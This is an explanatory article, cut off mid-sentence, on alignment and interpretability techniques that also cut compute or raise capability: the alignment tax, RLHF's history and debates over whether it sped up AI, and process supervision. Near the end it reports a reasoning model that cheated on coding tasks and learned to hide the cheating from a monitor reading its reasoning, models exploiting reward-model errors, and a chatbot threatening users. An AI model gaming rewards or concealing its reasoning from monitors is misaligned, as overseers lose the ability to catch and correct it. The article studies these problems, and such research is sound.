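# Alignment and interpretability techniques that also make AI systems cheaper or more capable

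## What it means for a safety technique to save compute

AI safety research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend and to explain what happens inside them. This work usually requires extra training or extra checks on outputs, or makes systems refuse requests they would otherwise have served. But some methods developed to supervise, inspect or correct AI models have also made the models better at ordinary tasks, or let developers reach the same performance with less computation.

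People who worry about AI disagree over whether to welcome safety methods that also improve performance. Companies want such methods anyway, so no law is needed for them to spread. But the methods also speed up the development of the systems whose risks worried their inventors. How much each consideration matters depends on the size of the gain and how soon someone else would have found the method.

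The systems discussed here are neural networks, functions that turn an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as the next word. A network has a very large number of adjustable settings, called *parameters*, which are set during training and normally don't change afterwards. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020 and that many older measurements use, has 175 billion. *Activations* are the intermediate numbers that the network computes as an input passes through its layers. They change with every input, so they carry information about how the network is processing it. Much of interpretability research, the study of networks' internal workings, consists of reading or altering activations.

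*Training compute* is the total arithmetic used to set a model's parameters. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. For language models, they estimate it as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or word pieces, in the training text. For GPT-3, which was trained on 300 billion tokens, the estimate is about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Training happens once, but the finished model uses *inference compute* every time it produces an answer, at roughly two operations per parameter for every token. A technique can reduce one kind of compute while increasing the other.

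### The alignment tax

A system is commonly called aligned when it tries to do what its designers or users intend. The *alignment tax* is what developers give up by building an aligned system instead of an unaligned equivalent. The reference entry on the forum LessWrong counts developer time, compute and performance as part of this tax. The earliest use recorded on Wiktionary is from a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

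In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed measuring the performance lost to alignment by the extra compute needed to make up for it. If an aligned model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match its unaligned counterpart, it uses twice the inference compute, so the alignment tax is 100%. Leike thought even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers can easily switch.

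The alignment tax can also be negative, and whether it is can depend on the model and the test. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested Anthropic's early language models with and without a prompt of about 4,600 words. The prompt consisted of fourteen invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On two tests of Python programming, it made small models significantly worse but made the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it slightly lowered performance at every model size.

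Not every definition leaves room for that result. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a plain difference,

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the score on a set of general tests and $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ are the parameters before and after safety training. A model that improves gets a negative number. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which concerns models that write out long reasoning before they answer, counts only a drop: if the reasoning score holds steady or rises, the tax is zero. Under that rule a *negative alignment tax*, in which a safety technique improves performance or lowers cost, cannot appear in the results at all.

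Safety techniques still often make models less capable. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists recent studies in which safety training disrupted a model's reasoning. But such studies measure different things, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of them, concludes that they don't justify assuming that a loss of usefulness is unavoidable.

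### Three quantities under one name

AE Studio's *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) urged researchers to look for techniques that make systems both safer and more capable. One reader replied that people use "alignment tax" for at least three quantities. The first is the difference in difficulty between building the nearest safe AI that is powerful enough to transform society and building the nearest dangerous one. The second is the expected difficulty of building such an AI given that it is safe, minus the expected difficulty of building one whether or not it is safe. The third is the average amount by which effort spent on alignment reduces a system's usefulness.

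The gap between the nearest dangerous system and the nearest safe one can differ from the expected extra difficulty of building a safe system, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the nearest dangerous system would take 100 units of work and the nearest safe one 120, a gap of 20. Suppose also that three in four of the systems people are likely to build are dangerous and take 110 units on average, while the rest are safe and take 150 on average. The average over both kinds is 120, so a safe system is expected to take 30 units more than the average system.

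Now suppose alignment researchers discover a training method that makes every AI system more useful and takes 10 units off every project. The alignment tax in the everyday sense is negative, because alignment work has made systems more useful. But the gap is still 20 and the expected extra difficulty is still 30, because the builders of dangerous systems use the method too.

The AE Studio team accepted this point. They replied that they hoped for techniques whose capability gain comes bundled with the safety gain, so that anyone who wants the most capable system has a reason to choose the safer design. In the numbers above, such a technique would take 10 units off the safe projects alone and halve the gap. People dispute whether any existing method works that way. Another reader doubted that even reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model against people's ratings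 of its outputs, does so, because the model would probably be no less capable if the raters rewarded only helpfulness and ignored harm.

Most evidence about particular techniques concerns the everyday sense of saving compute, because it is the only one of the three senses that anyone can measure yet. Measuring it takes only a model and a test.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A ten-point gain on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a ten-point gain on a reading test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) convert both into training compute in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They apply the technique to a model trained with compute $C$ and measure its performance, $p^*$. They then estimate the training compute $C'$ that a model without the technique would need to reach $p^*$. The *compute-equivalent gain* is $C'/C$. A gain of 5 means that the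 technique improved performance on that test as much as five times the training compute would have.

Their estimate for a technique called verification shows how the calculation works. Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-3 models attempt 7,500 math word problems a hundred times each, then trained a copy of the model, the verifier, to predict which solutions were correct. For each new problem, the original model generates 100 candidate solutions, and the one the verifier rates highest becomes the final answer. The baseline was the same kind of model with extra training on correct answers to the same problems.

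With verification, a model of about 6.7 billion parameters outperformed the 175-billion-parameter baseline. Both were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so the baseline took 175 / 6.7 ≈ 26 times as much training compute. Because the smaller model did better than the baseline, the gain is more than 26.

Training the verifier takes little compute. Its data come to 7,500 × 100 solutions of about 200 tokens each, or 150 million tokens, which is 0.05% of the 300 billion used in pretraining. Writing and rating 100 candidates, however, takes about 200 times the compute of a single answer from the small model. The large model is about 26 times the size of the small one, so the small model with its verifier uses almost eight times as much inference compute per problem as the large model it beats. At two operations per parameter per token, this extra compute cancels the whole saving on training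 after roughly 650 million problems. The method is therefore better suited to a laboratory that wants to show what a model can do than to a company with heavy traffic.

Compute is also only part of a technique's cost. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the extra training for InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI taught to follow instructions, used about 0.3% as much compute as GPT-3's original training. Leike guessed that the whole effort, including researchers and human labellers, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3.

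A gain may look large because the baseline is poor. If extra training barely improves scores on some test, any technique that does improve them will look equivalent to an enormous amount of compute. Authors also tend to choose tests that make their method look good. Toolformer, a model that learned to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools, shows a gain above 20 on factual, mathematical and date-related questions but none on translation, though one of its tools was a translator. Davidson and colleagues re-estimated the gain from prompting a model to reason step by step, using data from newer models, and got a smaller figure than the original PaLM experiments had implied. The largest PaLM model had been trained on too little text for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was.

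The gain can also change with scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore treat it as a function of compute, $f(C)$, defined so that the new method with compute $C/f(C)$ matches the old method with compute $C$. They trained small models using the Transformer, which underlies today's language models, and the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching a modest level of accuracy in predicting text, 29 times at a stricter level, and about 77 times at the compute budgets of 2017. Most of the smaller refinements they tested improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and their gains did not grow with scale.

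Their models had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the comparison with leading systems is an extrapolation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding and suggests that it arose because developers' budgets kept growing, which led them to look for methods that work well at large budgets. A gain measured on a small research model may therefore be smaller or larger than what a frontier developer would get.

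Gains from separate techniques do not simply multiply. Gundlach and colleagues combined several refinements and measured a total gain of 7.9 times, whereas multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7. Multiplying the savings from half a dozen safety techniques would probably overstate their combined savings too.

### A better model, a cheaper model, a cheaper safeguard

With a compute-equivalent gain of 5, a developer can train a more capable model with the same compute, or match the old performance with about a fifth of it. Davidson and colleagues point out that these two ways of reading the gain give the same figure only if the gain is constant across scales. Saving compute in training is different from saving it when the model runs. A small model that matches a large one uses less compute for every answer, while verification saves training compute but uses far more for inference.

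Making a safeguard cheaper does not make the model more capable, though people often confuse the two. Suppose a company has a second model of the same size read each output, which roughly doubles the inference bill. The company then replaces that monitor with a small classifier that reads activations the first model has already computed, which adds only 1% to the first model's bill. The alignment tax has fallen from about 100% to 1%, but the model has gained no new abilities, and the company still pays more than it would without a monitor.

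According to the EA Forum's entry on the *alignment tax*, Christiano's 2019 talk distinguished reducing the tax, as a technique that saves compute does, from getting people to pay it. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, recommend work that reduces the tax because future developers will weigh costs against benefits when choosing safety features. A technique that saves compute can still speed up capability indirectly if the company spends the savings on a bigger model, but so can any other saving.

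### Why alignment and capability are hard to separate

Alignment and capability overlap by definition. The designers of a chess program intend it to win, so a version that wins more often is more capable and also does more of what they intend. A chatbot that ignores instructions is neither aligned nor useful. AE Studio's post offers evidence that GPT-4 is both more useful and more aligned than the raw model underneath it. One reader objected that usefulness and alignment, in that comparison, are two measures of a similar thing.

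Another objection in the same discussion is more damaging, I think, to the usual way of keeping score.

Training a raw model into an assistant teaches it to answer questions, which makes it more useful, and to refuse dangerous ones, which makes it slightly less useful. The training as a whole can therefore have a negative alignment tax even though the refusals have a positive one. A fair test of the safety component would compare the finished assistant with one trained only to be helpful.

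Alignment and capability overlap only partly. Faster chips and better training algorithms make systems more capable without addressing what those systems try to do. A system could also be highly capable and still misaligned if it pursued goals of its own.

Hendrycks and Mazeika propose measuring the overlap. A change that improves a model's score on a safety measure may also raise its general abilities. They call this rise a *capability externality*, and ask researchers to report it alongside the safety result and preferably to avoid it. One of their examples is learning what users prefer. Users prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences can amount to making the model smarter.

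Safety tests can hide the effect. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) checked whether scores on common safety benchmarks correlate with a single measure of general capability, which accounts for around 70% of chat models' performance across benchmarks. Where the correlation is high, a developer can get better safety scores just by training a bigger model.

In *Defining alignment research* (2024), Richard Ngo doubts that anyone can sort research by its effects. He sees alignment and capability as properties of AI systems, and thinks that applying the words to research causes problems. Important findings have many uses, often ones that nobody foresaw. If researchers disagree about how hard alignment is, they also disagree about which effects are good. Most machine-learning research improves performance on narrow tasks, so it belongs in neither category.

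Ngo would instead call work alignment research to the extent that it focuses on worst-case behaviour and understanding a model's cognition, rather than on average performance and engineering. Researchers can use this definition to guide their work before they know the results. Work that fits the definition can still have side effects, and Ngo's own examples include interpretability methods that also elicit more capable behaviour from models.

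The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Tests can detect an externality in the model a researcher has just trained, but they can't predict what other people will do with the idea. An interpretability paper may leave every benchmark score unchanged and still lead someone else to an architecture that needs less compute. Such effects become visible only later, which is a reason to study past cases.

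### Five questions to ask of a case

1. Who developed the technique, and why? A method may come from a safety team, from a team trying to improve a product, or from both independently. If the safety motive came later, the case says little about what safety research tends to produce.

2. What did it gain, and over which baseline? A comparison with a raw model, with a strong existing method and with an assistant trained only for helpfulness can yield three different answers. The costs of applying the technique belong in the same calculation.

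3. At what scale did anyone measure the gain? A saving on a model with a few million parameters is weak evidence about one many thousands of times larger.

4. Did leading models adopt it? *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are likelier to use safety techniques that are simple to implement and cost little general capability, so adoption is some evidence of a low tax. It is often hard to establish. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in 2024, a reader of AE Studio's post noted that the public documentation neither confirmed nor denied the use of process supervision, which rewards each step of a model's reasoning.

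5. How long was the *counterfactual delay*, meaning how much later would the advance have arrived without the work that gets the credit? Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models have grown 4.1-fold a year. A technique with a gain of 4 at that scale is therefore worth about a year of growth in spending. But if another group would have published the same idea three months later, the safety researchers brought the gain forward by only three months. Independent discovery is common enough to matter: one commenter on the AE Studio post described a method of having an AI agent think through the consequences of an action before taking it, and added that several people seemed to have invented it separately, often with alignment in mind.

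## Reward models trained on human judgements

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began as alignment research and is now an ordinary part of building a chatbot. It helps with tasks such as summarization, where nobody can write a formula for a good summary but most people can read two and pick the better one. RLHF converts many such choices into a numerical score, then trains a model to write outputs that score well.

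### How comparisons become training

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. People first wrote good answers to a collection of prompts, and the researchers trained the language model to imitate them. This step, called *supervised fine-tuning*, produces the starting model for the later steps.

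The starting model then wrote several answers to each prompt, and people ranked them. The researchers used the rankings to train a *reward model*, which is a language model altered so that it outputs a single number, $r(x, y)$, for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that is closely related to chess ratings, connects these numbers to people's choices. If $y_w$ is the answer a person preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected, the predicted probability of that choice is

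$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores predict a coin flip. A lead of one point predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a lead of two points predicts 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible, by minimising the loss

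$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\right].$$

The loss is 0.31 when the reward model scores the preferred answer one point above the other and 1.31 when it scores it one point below, so confident mistakes produce the largest corrections. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which used their time well because one ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

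In the last step the language model practises against the reward model. It writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person has to read these answers. The quantity that training maximises is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} \right],$$

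where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer and $\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the starting model. The second term is a penalty for drifting. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an answer that has become 100 times as likely as it was at the start costs 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46 points, and has to earn at least that much extra reward to be worthwhile.

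The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates the raters. It learned from answers like those of the starting model, and its scores become unreliable on very different text. Gao, Schulman and Hilton demonstrated the problem in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model as a stand-in for human raters, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimised language models against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

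### From a backflip to InstructGPT

In June 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. Their raters watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and chose the clip that came closer to the goal. About 900 choices, less than an hour of work, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, although nobody had written a reward function for a backflip. Across the paper's tasks, raters gave feedback on less than 1% of what the systems did.

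Christiano's motive for training reward models on human judgements was safety. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he recalls that most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. He wanted to work on more ambitious schemes, such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Those schemes also depend on learning from costly judgements, so he set out to show that this basic step worked. He considered using simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing.

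Moving from robots to language took longer than Christiano had planned. A prototype with an LSTM language model in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first project on language models in 2019. In a follow-up on summarising text, published in 2020, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on human feedback wrote better summaries than a supervised model about ten times its size. Some of the team then began putting the method into products. Ryan Lowe came to lead this work, which produced InstructGPT.

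For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write or rank answers to prompts, which came mostly from customers of its API. About 13,000 prompts were used for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for training the reward model and 31,000 for the final reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters this way.

On prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training, the contractors preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85 ± 3% of the time. Other raters, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with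 41% for GPT-3. It gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but it did no better on two tests of social bias.

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning of the largest InstructGPT model together took only 1.8% as much compute as GPT-3's original training. The two stages used 4.9 and 60 petaflop/s-days respectively, against 3,640 for the original training (a petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second). Davidson and colleagues estimated a much lower share, 0.3%. OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default in its API in January 2022, so the customers whose prompts had supplied the data were soon using the models.

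### Why the gain is 130-fold on one test and zero on the next

Davidson and colleagues estimate that InstructGPT's compute-equivalent gain is more than 3,900 for following instructions and more than 130 on some other language benchmarks, with no gain on many others. We can reconstruct the 130 in the same way as the figure for verification. The largest model has 175 / 1.3 ≈ 135 times as many parameters as the smallest, so if the smallest model with RLHF beats the largest without it, the gain is at least about 135.

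It is this large because extra compute barely improves the baseline. GPT-3 learned to continue web pages, and a plausible continuation of a question may be an answer or a list of further questions. A larger GPT-3 is better at continuing text but not much more likely to follow instructions.

Standard benchmarks mostly measure what a model knows or can work out. They usually supply a few solved examples or a fixed format, from which even a model without fine-tuning can infer the task. Fine-tuning with 2% of the compute used for the original training adds little knowledge. The first version of InstructGPT got worse at two tests of reading comprehension, at choosing the most plausible ending to a passage, and at translating French into English. Ouyang and colleagues call this an alignment tax. They removed most of it by mixing ordinary next-word training into the reinforcement learning, and the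 raters liked the resulting answers as much as before.

Stronger baselines also shrink the gain. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons against GPT-3, but only 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples of how to behave. A well-written prompt, which costs almost nothing, recovered part of the difference. Raters also preferred InstructGPT to the supervised baseline about 73% of the time, a clear advantage for the reward model over imitation alone. This is the comparison that matters for judging what RLHF added, because supervised fine-tuning was the obvious thing for a company to try first.

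RLHF therefore made the 1.3-billion-parameter model much better at applying its knowledge to the user's request, which was what many customers had been missing. Its knowledge was still that of a small model, so the factor of 130 does not mean that it gained the abilities of a 175-billion-parameter model.

### Did RLHF research speed up AI?

If RLHF made language models worth paying for, safety researchers may have helped start the commercial race that many of them feared. Christiano thinks the effect was small. In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he wrote that imitation learning works nearly as well as RLHF, that cruder fixes can deal with many obvious problems, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered to their profits. He also expects safety research in general to contribute only a small part of total progress, because few people do it and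 they are not trying to speed up AI development. His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

In the comments on Christiano's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he was "very confused" by this. He thought RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He compared its effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. He also doubted that anyone else had been about to do the same, because OpenAI had taken a long time to get from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, and the only other lab he could name with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded.

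Christiano answered that ChatGPT differed from GPT-3 in other ways. OpenAI had trained it to hold a conversation and had put it on a free public website, and the underlying model had improved. The public had not noticed how good language models had become, so some product was going to surprise them sooner or later. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

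Two models that OpenAI offered in 2022 allow a partial test of what human feedback adds. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate outputs that human reviewers had rated highly, and trained text-davinci-003 with PPO against a reward model. Christiano had seen head-to-head comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was better by a real but modest amount. Another commenter, who had used text-davinci-002 in small Turing tests, found ChatGPT much better at dialogue as soon as he tried it. Because both text-davinci models depended on human ratings, comparing them shows what a reward model and PPO add to the simpler method, but not how a model would have performed without any human feedback. OpenAI may also have changed the training data between the two versions.

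Average quality may also be the wrong thing to compare. One participant suggested that RLHF is only slightly better than supervised training at producing good answers but much better at preventing terrible ones, which are what a company worries about before a launch. Habryka soon cited an example, the Bing chatbot known as Sydney, which Microsoft released in February 2023 and which insulted and threatened some of its users. Gwern Branwen had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. Relying on that guess, Habryka called Sydney economically unviable and took it as a sign of what the next-best method would have delivered. Someone replied that Sydney also repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not, which suggested that Microsoft had done the supervised training badly. Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained the model, which weakens the example.

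In the discussion, Christiano estimated that advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had brought it forward by something closer to eight to sixteen weeks. Both estimates cover ChatGPT as a product and everything that followed from its release, so neither measures the effect of RLHF.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Habryka estimated total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, and Christiano was willing to say that ChatGPT had raised it by $10 billion, or 2–5%. Christiano thought an increase of that size might shorten AI development by one or two weeks. Habryka expected the new money to matter three to five times as much as the average dollar, because more of it would go directly into building general AI. He also gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT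 had made the race between companies much worse.

They disagree more about RLHF itself. Habryka credited it with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, or at least four to eight weeks by his figures. Christiano thought a ChatGPT trained with supervised learning instead would have done about as well, which implies that RLHF's share was a small part of one to four weeks.

Conjecture, an alignment company, rejects the replaceability argument more generally in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). It argues that few people work at the cutting edge of machine learning, so an idea that seems obvious to one of them may not occur to anyone else for years. It also argues that early progress compounds, so a small push now makes a large difference to capability later, and that these pushes add up if every alignment researcher excuses one.

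The first argument is sound, but the second needs a correction. Suppose some measure of capability doubles every year and a new technique raises it by 5% once. Capability then reaches every later threshold about three and a half weeks early (log₂ 1.05 of a year), even though the gap between the improved and original curves keeps widening. The time saved grows only if the technique also raises the rate of growth, for instance by attracting investors. That is Habryka's argument, and it depends more on ChatGPT's commercial success than on compounding.

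Christiano's second defence is that if researchers had held RLHF back, people would have underestimated language models for longer, and progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. Conjecture replies that revealing a hidden ability is the same as advancing AI. Its example is asking a model to reason step by step. A small circle of people around the game AI Dungeon had known about this technique for a few years before it spread, and once it was public, laboratories began training models to reason this way.

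The evidence is mixed on how soon others would have found RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues list earlier work by other groups that used human feedback as a reward in translation, dialogue and story generation, some of it from 2018 or before. Two other groups independently trained models to follow written instructions, and published them as FLAN and T0 in 2021. Raters much preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3 models trained on either group's data, which consisted of academic language tasks rather than customers' requests. The techniques were thus widely available, and a competent company with customers to please would probably have combined them within a few years. Christiano and Habryka could not settle whether it would have taken three months or three years.

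RLHF may have had a larger effect earlier, by giving researchers a reason to train larger language models. The forum essay *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* cites a book by the journalist Karen Hao, who reports that Amodei wanted a language model good enough for people to give it feedback about their values. GPT-1 was too limited, so he and other safety researchers at OpenAI joined Alec Radford in training larger models. Amodei has also said that the models were scaled up because they weren't yet smart enough for RLHF. If so, the wish to test an alignment method helped produce GPT-2 and GPT-3, which matters much more than whether ChatGPT came out a few weeks earlier or later.

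The essay describes itself as a countercase, not a balanced analysis, and acknowledges that Ilya Sutskever, who was not part of the safety group, officially directed the scaling. Christiano partly agrees with the criticism. He thinks safety-minded people's involvement in training language models is a better argument against their record than RLHF is, but he notes that researchers with no alignment motive developed the Transformer and the pretraining method behind GPT.

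Nielsen (2025) makes a more basic objection in *ASI existential risk*. He thinks the main danger of superintelligence is the power it would give to anyone, whether or not it obeys its users. On that view, much alignment work brings catastrophic capabilities closer even when it succeeds, and making a system more obedient does little to offset the harm.

### Rewarding each step

The reward model in RLHF scores a finished answer. This is a crude signal for a long piece of reasoning, because a solution can reach the right number through two errors that cancel out. *Outcome supervision* gives such a solution full reward, whereas *process supervision* scores each step for correctness.

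Safety researchers had a particular reason to prefer rewarding sound reasoning steps. A system rewarded only for results may learn to get them in ways nobody intended, whereas one rewarded for sound steps has to reason in a way that people can follow and approve. Many expected this to reduce performance somewhat, but Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that it improved performance in mathematics.

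The solutions came from a version of GPT-4 that had not been through RLHF. Human labellers marked each step as correct, incorrect or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The training set contains 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers used it to train a process reward model, which predicts the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Ten steps that each have a 95% chance of being correct give a score of 0.60, and a single step at 10% lowers the score of an otherwise perfect solution to 0.10.

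For comparison, they trained an outcome reward model on about ten times as many solutions, which a program had graded by checking the final answer. They then had GPT-4 write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems and let each reward model choose one. The process model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, and the outcome model did so for 72.4%. Taking the most common answer, without a reward model, gave 69.6%. The process model's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from.

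The process model also did better on 234 questions from recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, which GPT-4 could not have seen in training. It got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer.

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so comparing them did not isolate the effect of the kind of feedback. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with small models, pretrained with about 200 times less compute, and used their large process model in place of human labellers. They trained every small reward model on the same solutions and varied only the kind of feedback. Feedback on steps gave better results at every amount of data. They also found that each label was about 2.6 times as useful when they chose solutions that looked convincing but ended in a wrong answer.

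An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found no such advantage. On primary-school word problems, the two kinds of supervision led to about the same rate of wrong answers, though process supervision needed less data. The OpenAI team attributes the difference to scale, since in their own results a little process supervision worked about as well as a lot of outcome supervision. Davidson and colleagues estimate that process-based feedback has a compute-equivalent gain of about 8 on a mathematics benchmark, compared with a verifier trained on outcomes.

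Lightman and colleagues conclude that process supervision "incurs a negative alignment tax", but their measurements support a narrower claim. People produced more than a million step labels before filtering, whereas a program can check final answers with almost no human work. They argue that in harder fields no program can check the answer, and that finding the first mistake is then about as much work as judging the whole solution. That is reasonable, but they tested mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

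More importantly, the experiment measured performance, but not safety. The researchers used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions and deliberately did not train GPT-4 against it. They inferred the safety gain from an argument about what a model learns when the reward shapes its reasoning, which did not happen in this experiment.

### What happened when laboratories tried it at scale

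DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, tried to train a model against step-level rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on an openly released reasoning model, lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. Steps were hard to define outside well-structured mathematics. Judging whether a step was right was even harder, because automatic labels were unreliable and human labels were too slow to collect at scale. Once the team trained against the reward model, the model in training learned to exploit its mistakes, so the team would have had to keep retraining the reward model. DeepSeek granted that process reward models are good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, which is how OpenAI had used them, but found the benefit too small to justify the extra compute in large-scale reinforcement learning.

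Developers usually make automatic labels by having a model finish a partial solution many times, then scoring the last step of that partial solution by how often the result is correct. These labels can be wrong because a model can recover from a bad step by luck, or fail after a good one. Researchers on Alibaba's Qwen models reported in 2025 that reward models trained on such labels were worse at finding errors than ones trained on the judgements of people or of a strong language model. They also warned that testing reward models by letting them choose among solutions, as Lightman and colleagues did, can overrate those that have learned to judge the final answer rather than the steps.

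There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that feedback on steps is fundamentally more informative than feedback on results. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), Jia, Rakhlin and Xie proved that, if the data cover the kinds of steps a good solution would take, learning from results needs more data than learning from steps by at most a factor polynomial in the length of the solution. In principle, an algorithm can work out which steps were good from the results alone. That factor can still be large when a solution runs to thousands of steps, so the theorem is compatible with the advantage that OpenAI measured for step feedback. But it suggests that the advantage comes from the limits of current algorithms and datasets, and may shrink as these improve.

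Later work has also complicated the safety argument for process supervision. In 2025 Bowen Baker, who co-wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step*, and other researchers at OpenAI studied a reasoning model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks. It often wrote down its plan to cheat, so a second model could catch it by reading its reasoning. The researchers then made the second model's assessment part of the reward. With enough training, the model still cheated but stopped mentioning it. The researchers had penalised suspicious thoughts, whereas process supervision rewards correct steps, but in both cases the reward depends on the text of the reasoning. Developers who want to use that text as honest evidence of what a model is doing therefore have a reason not to base rewards on it.

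### Learned rewards beside checked ones

Developers have largely stopped using learned reward models for problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek trained an experimental version of R1 on mathematics and programming by rewarding correct results and the right format. It used no learned reward model because it feared that the model being trained would exploit one. The model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Checking answers with a program is cheaper than using a reward model and harder to exploit, so the largest recent gains in reasoning have depended less on RLHF's reward models than ChatGPT did.

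Developers still use learned reward models for tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. DeepSeek used reward models trained on preferences to train R1 to be helpful and harmless in ordinary conversation. It used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against them led the model to exploit their errors. For DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, the company used rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks and had a language model grade general tasks against criteria written for each prompt. The companies with the strongest closed models publish much less about their rewards, so it is hard to say how closely their practice resembles DeepSeek's.

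Judging the reasoning itself has returned in mathematics, for problems that ask for a proof. A proof has no final answer to compare with a key, and a correct conclusion is not enough if the argument has a gap. For DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), DeepSeek trained one model to find faults in a proof and score it, and another to check that those faults were real. The score then served as the reward for a model that writes proofs. The grader gives one score for the whole proof, not one for each line, but it has to read every line to do so. It first learned to grade from proofs that human experts had marked.

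## Induction heads and cheaper alternatives to attention

RLHF was alignment research from the start. Induction heads affected capability less directly. Safety researchers described this mechanism after finding it inside language models, and a group of university researchers used the description to design a faster model.

They wanted to replace attention, the operation that lets a Transformer draw on earlier tokens when it processes a new one. For every token, an *attention head* computes three lists of numbers: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The head compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far. The better the match, the more of that token's value goes into the output:

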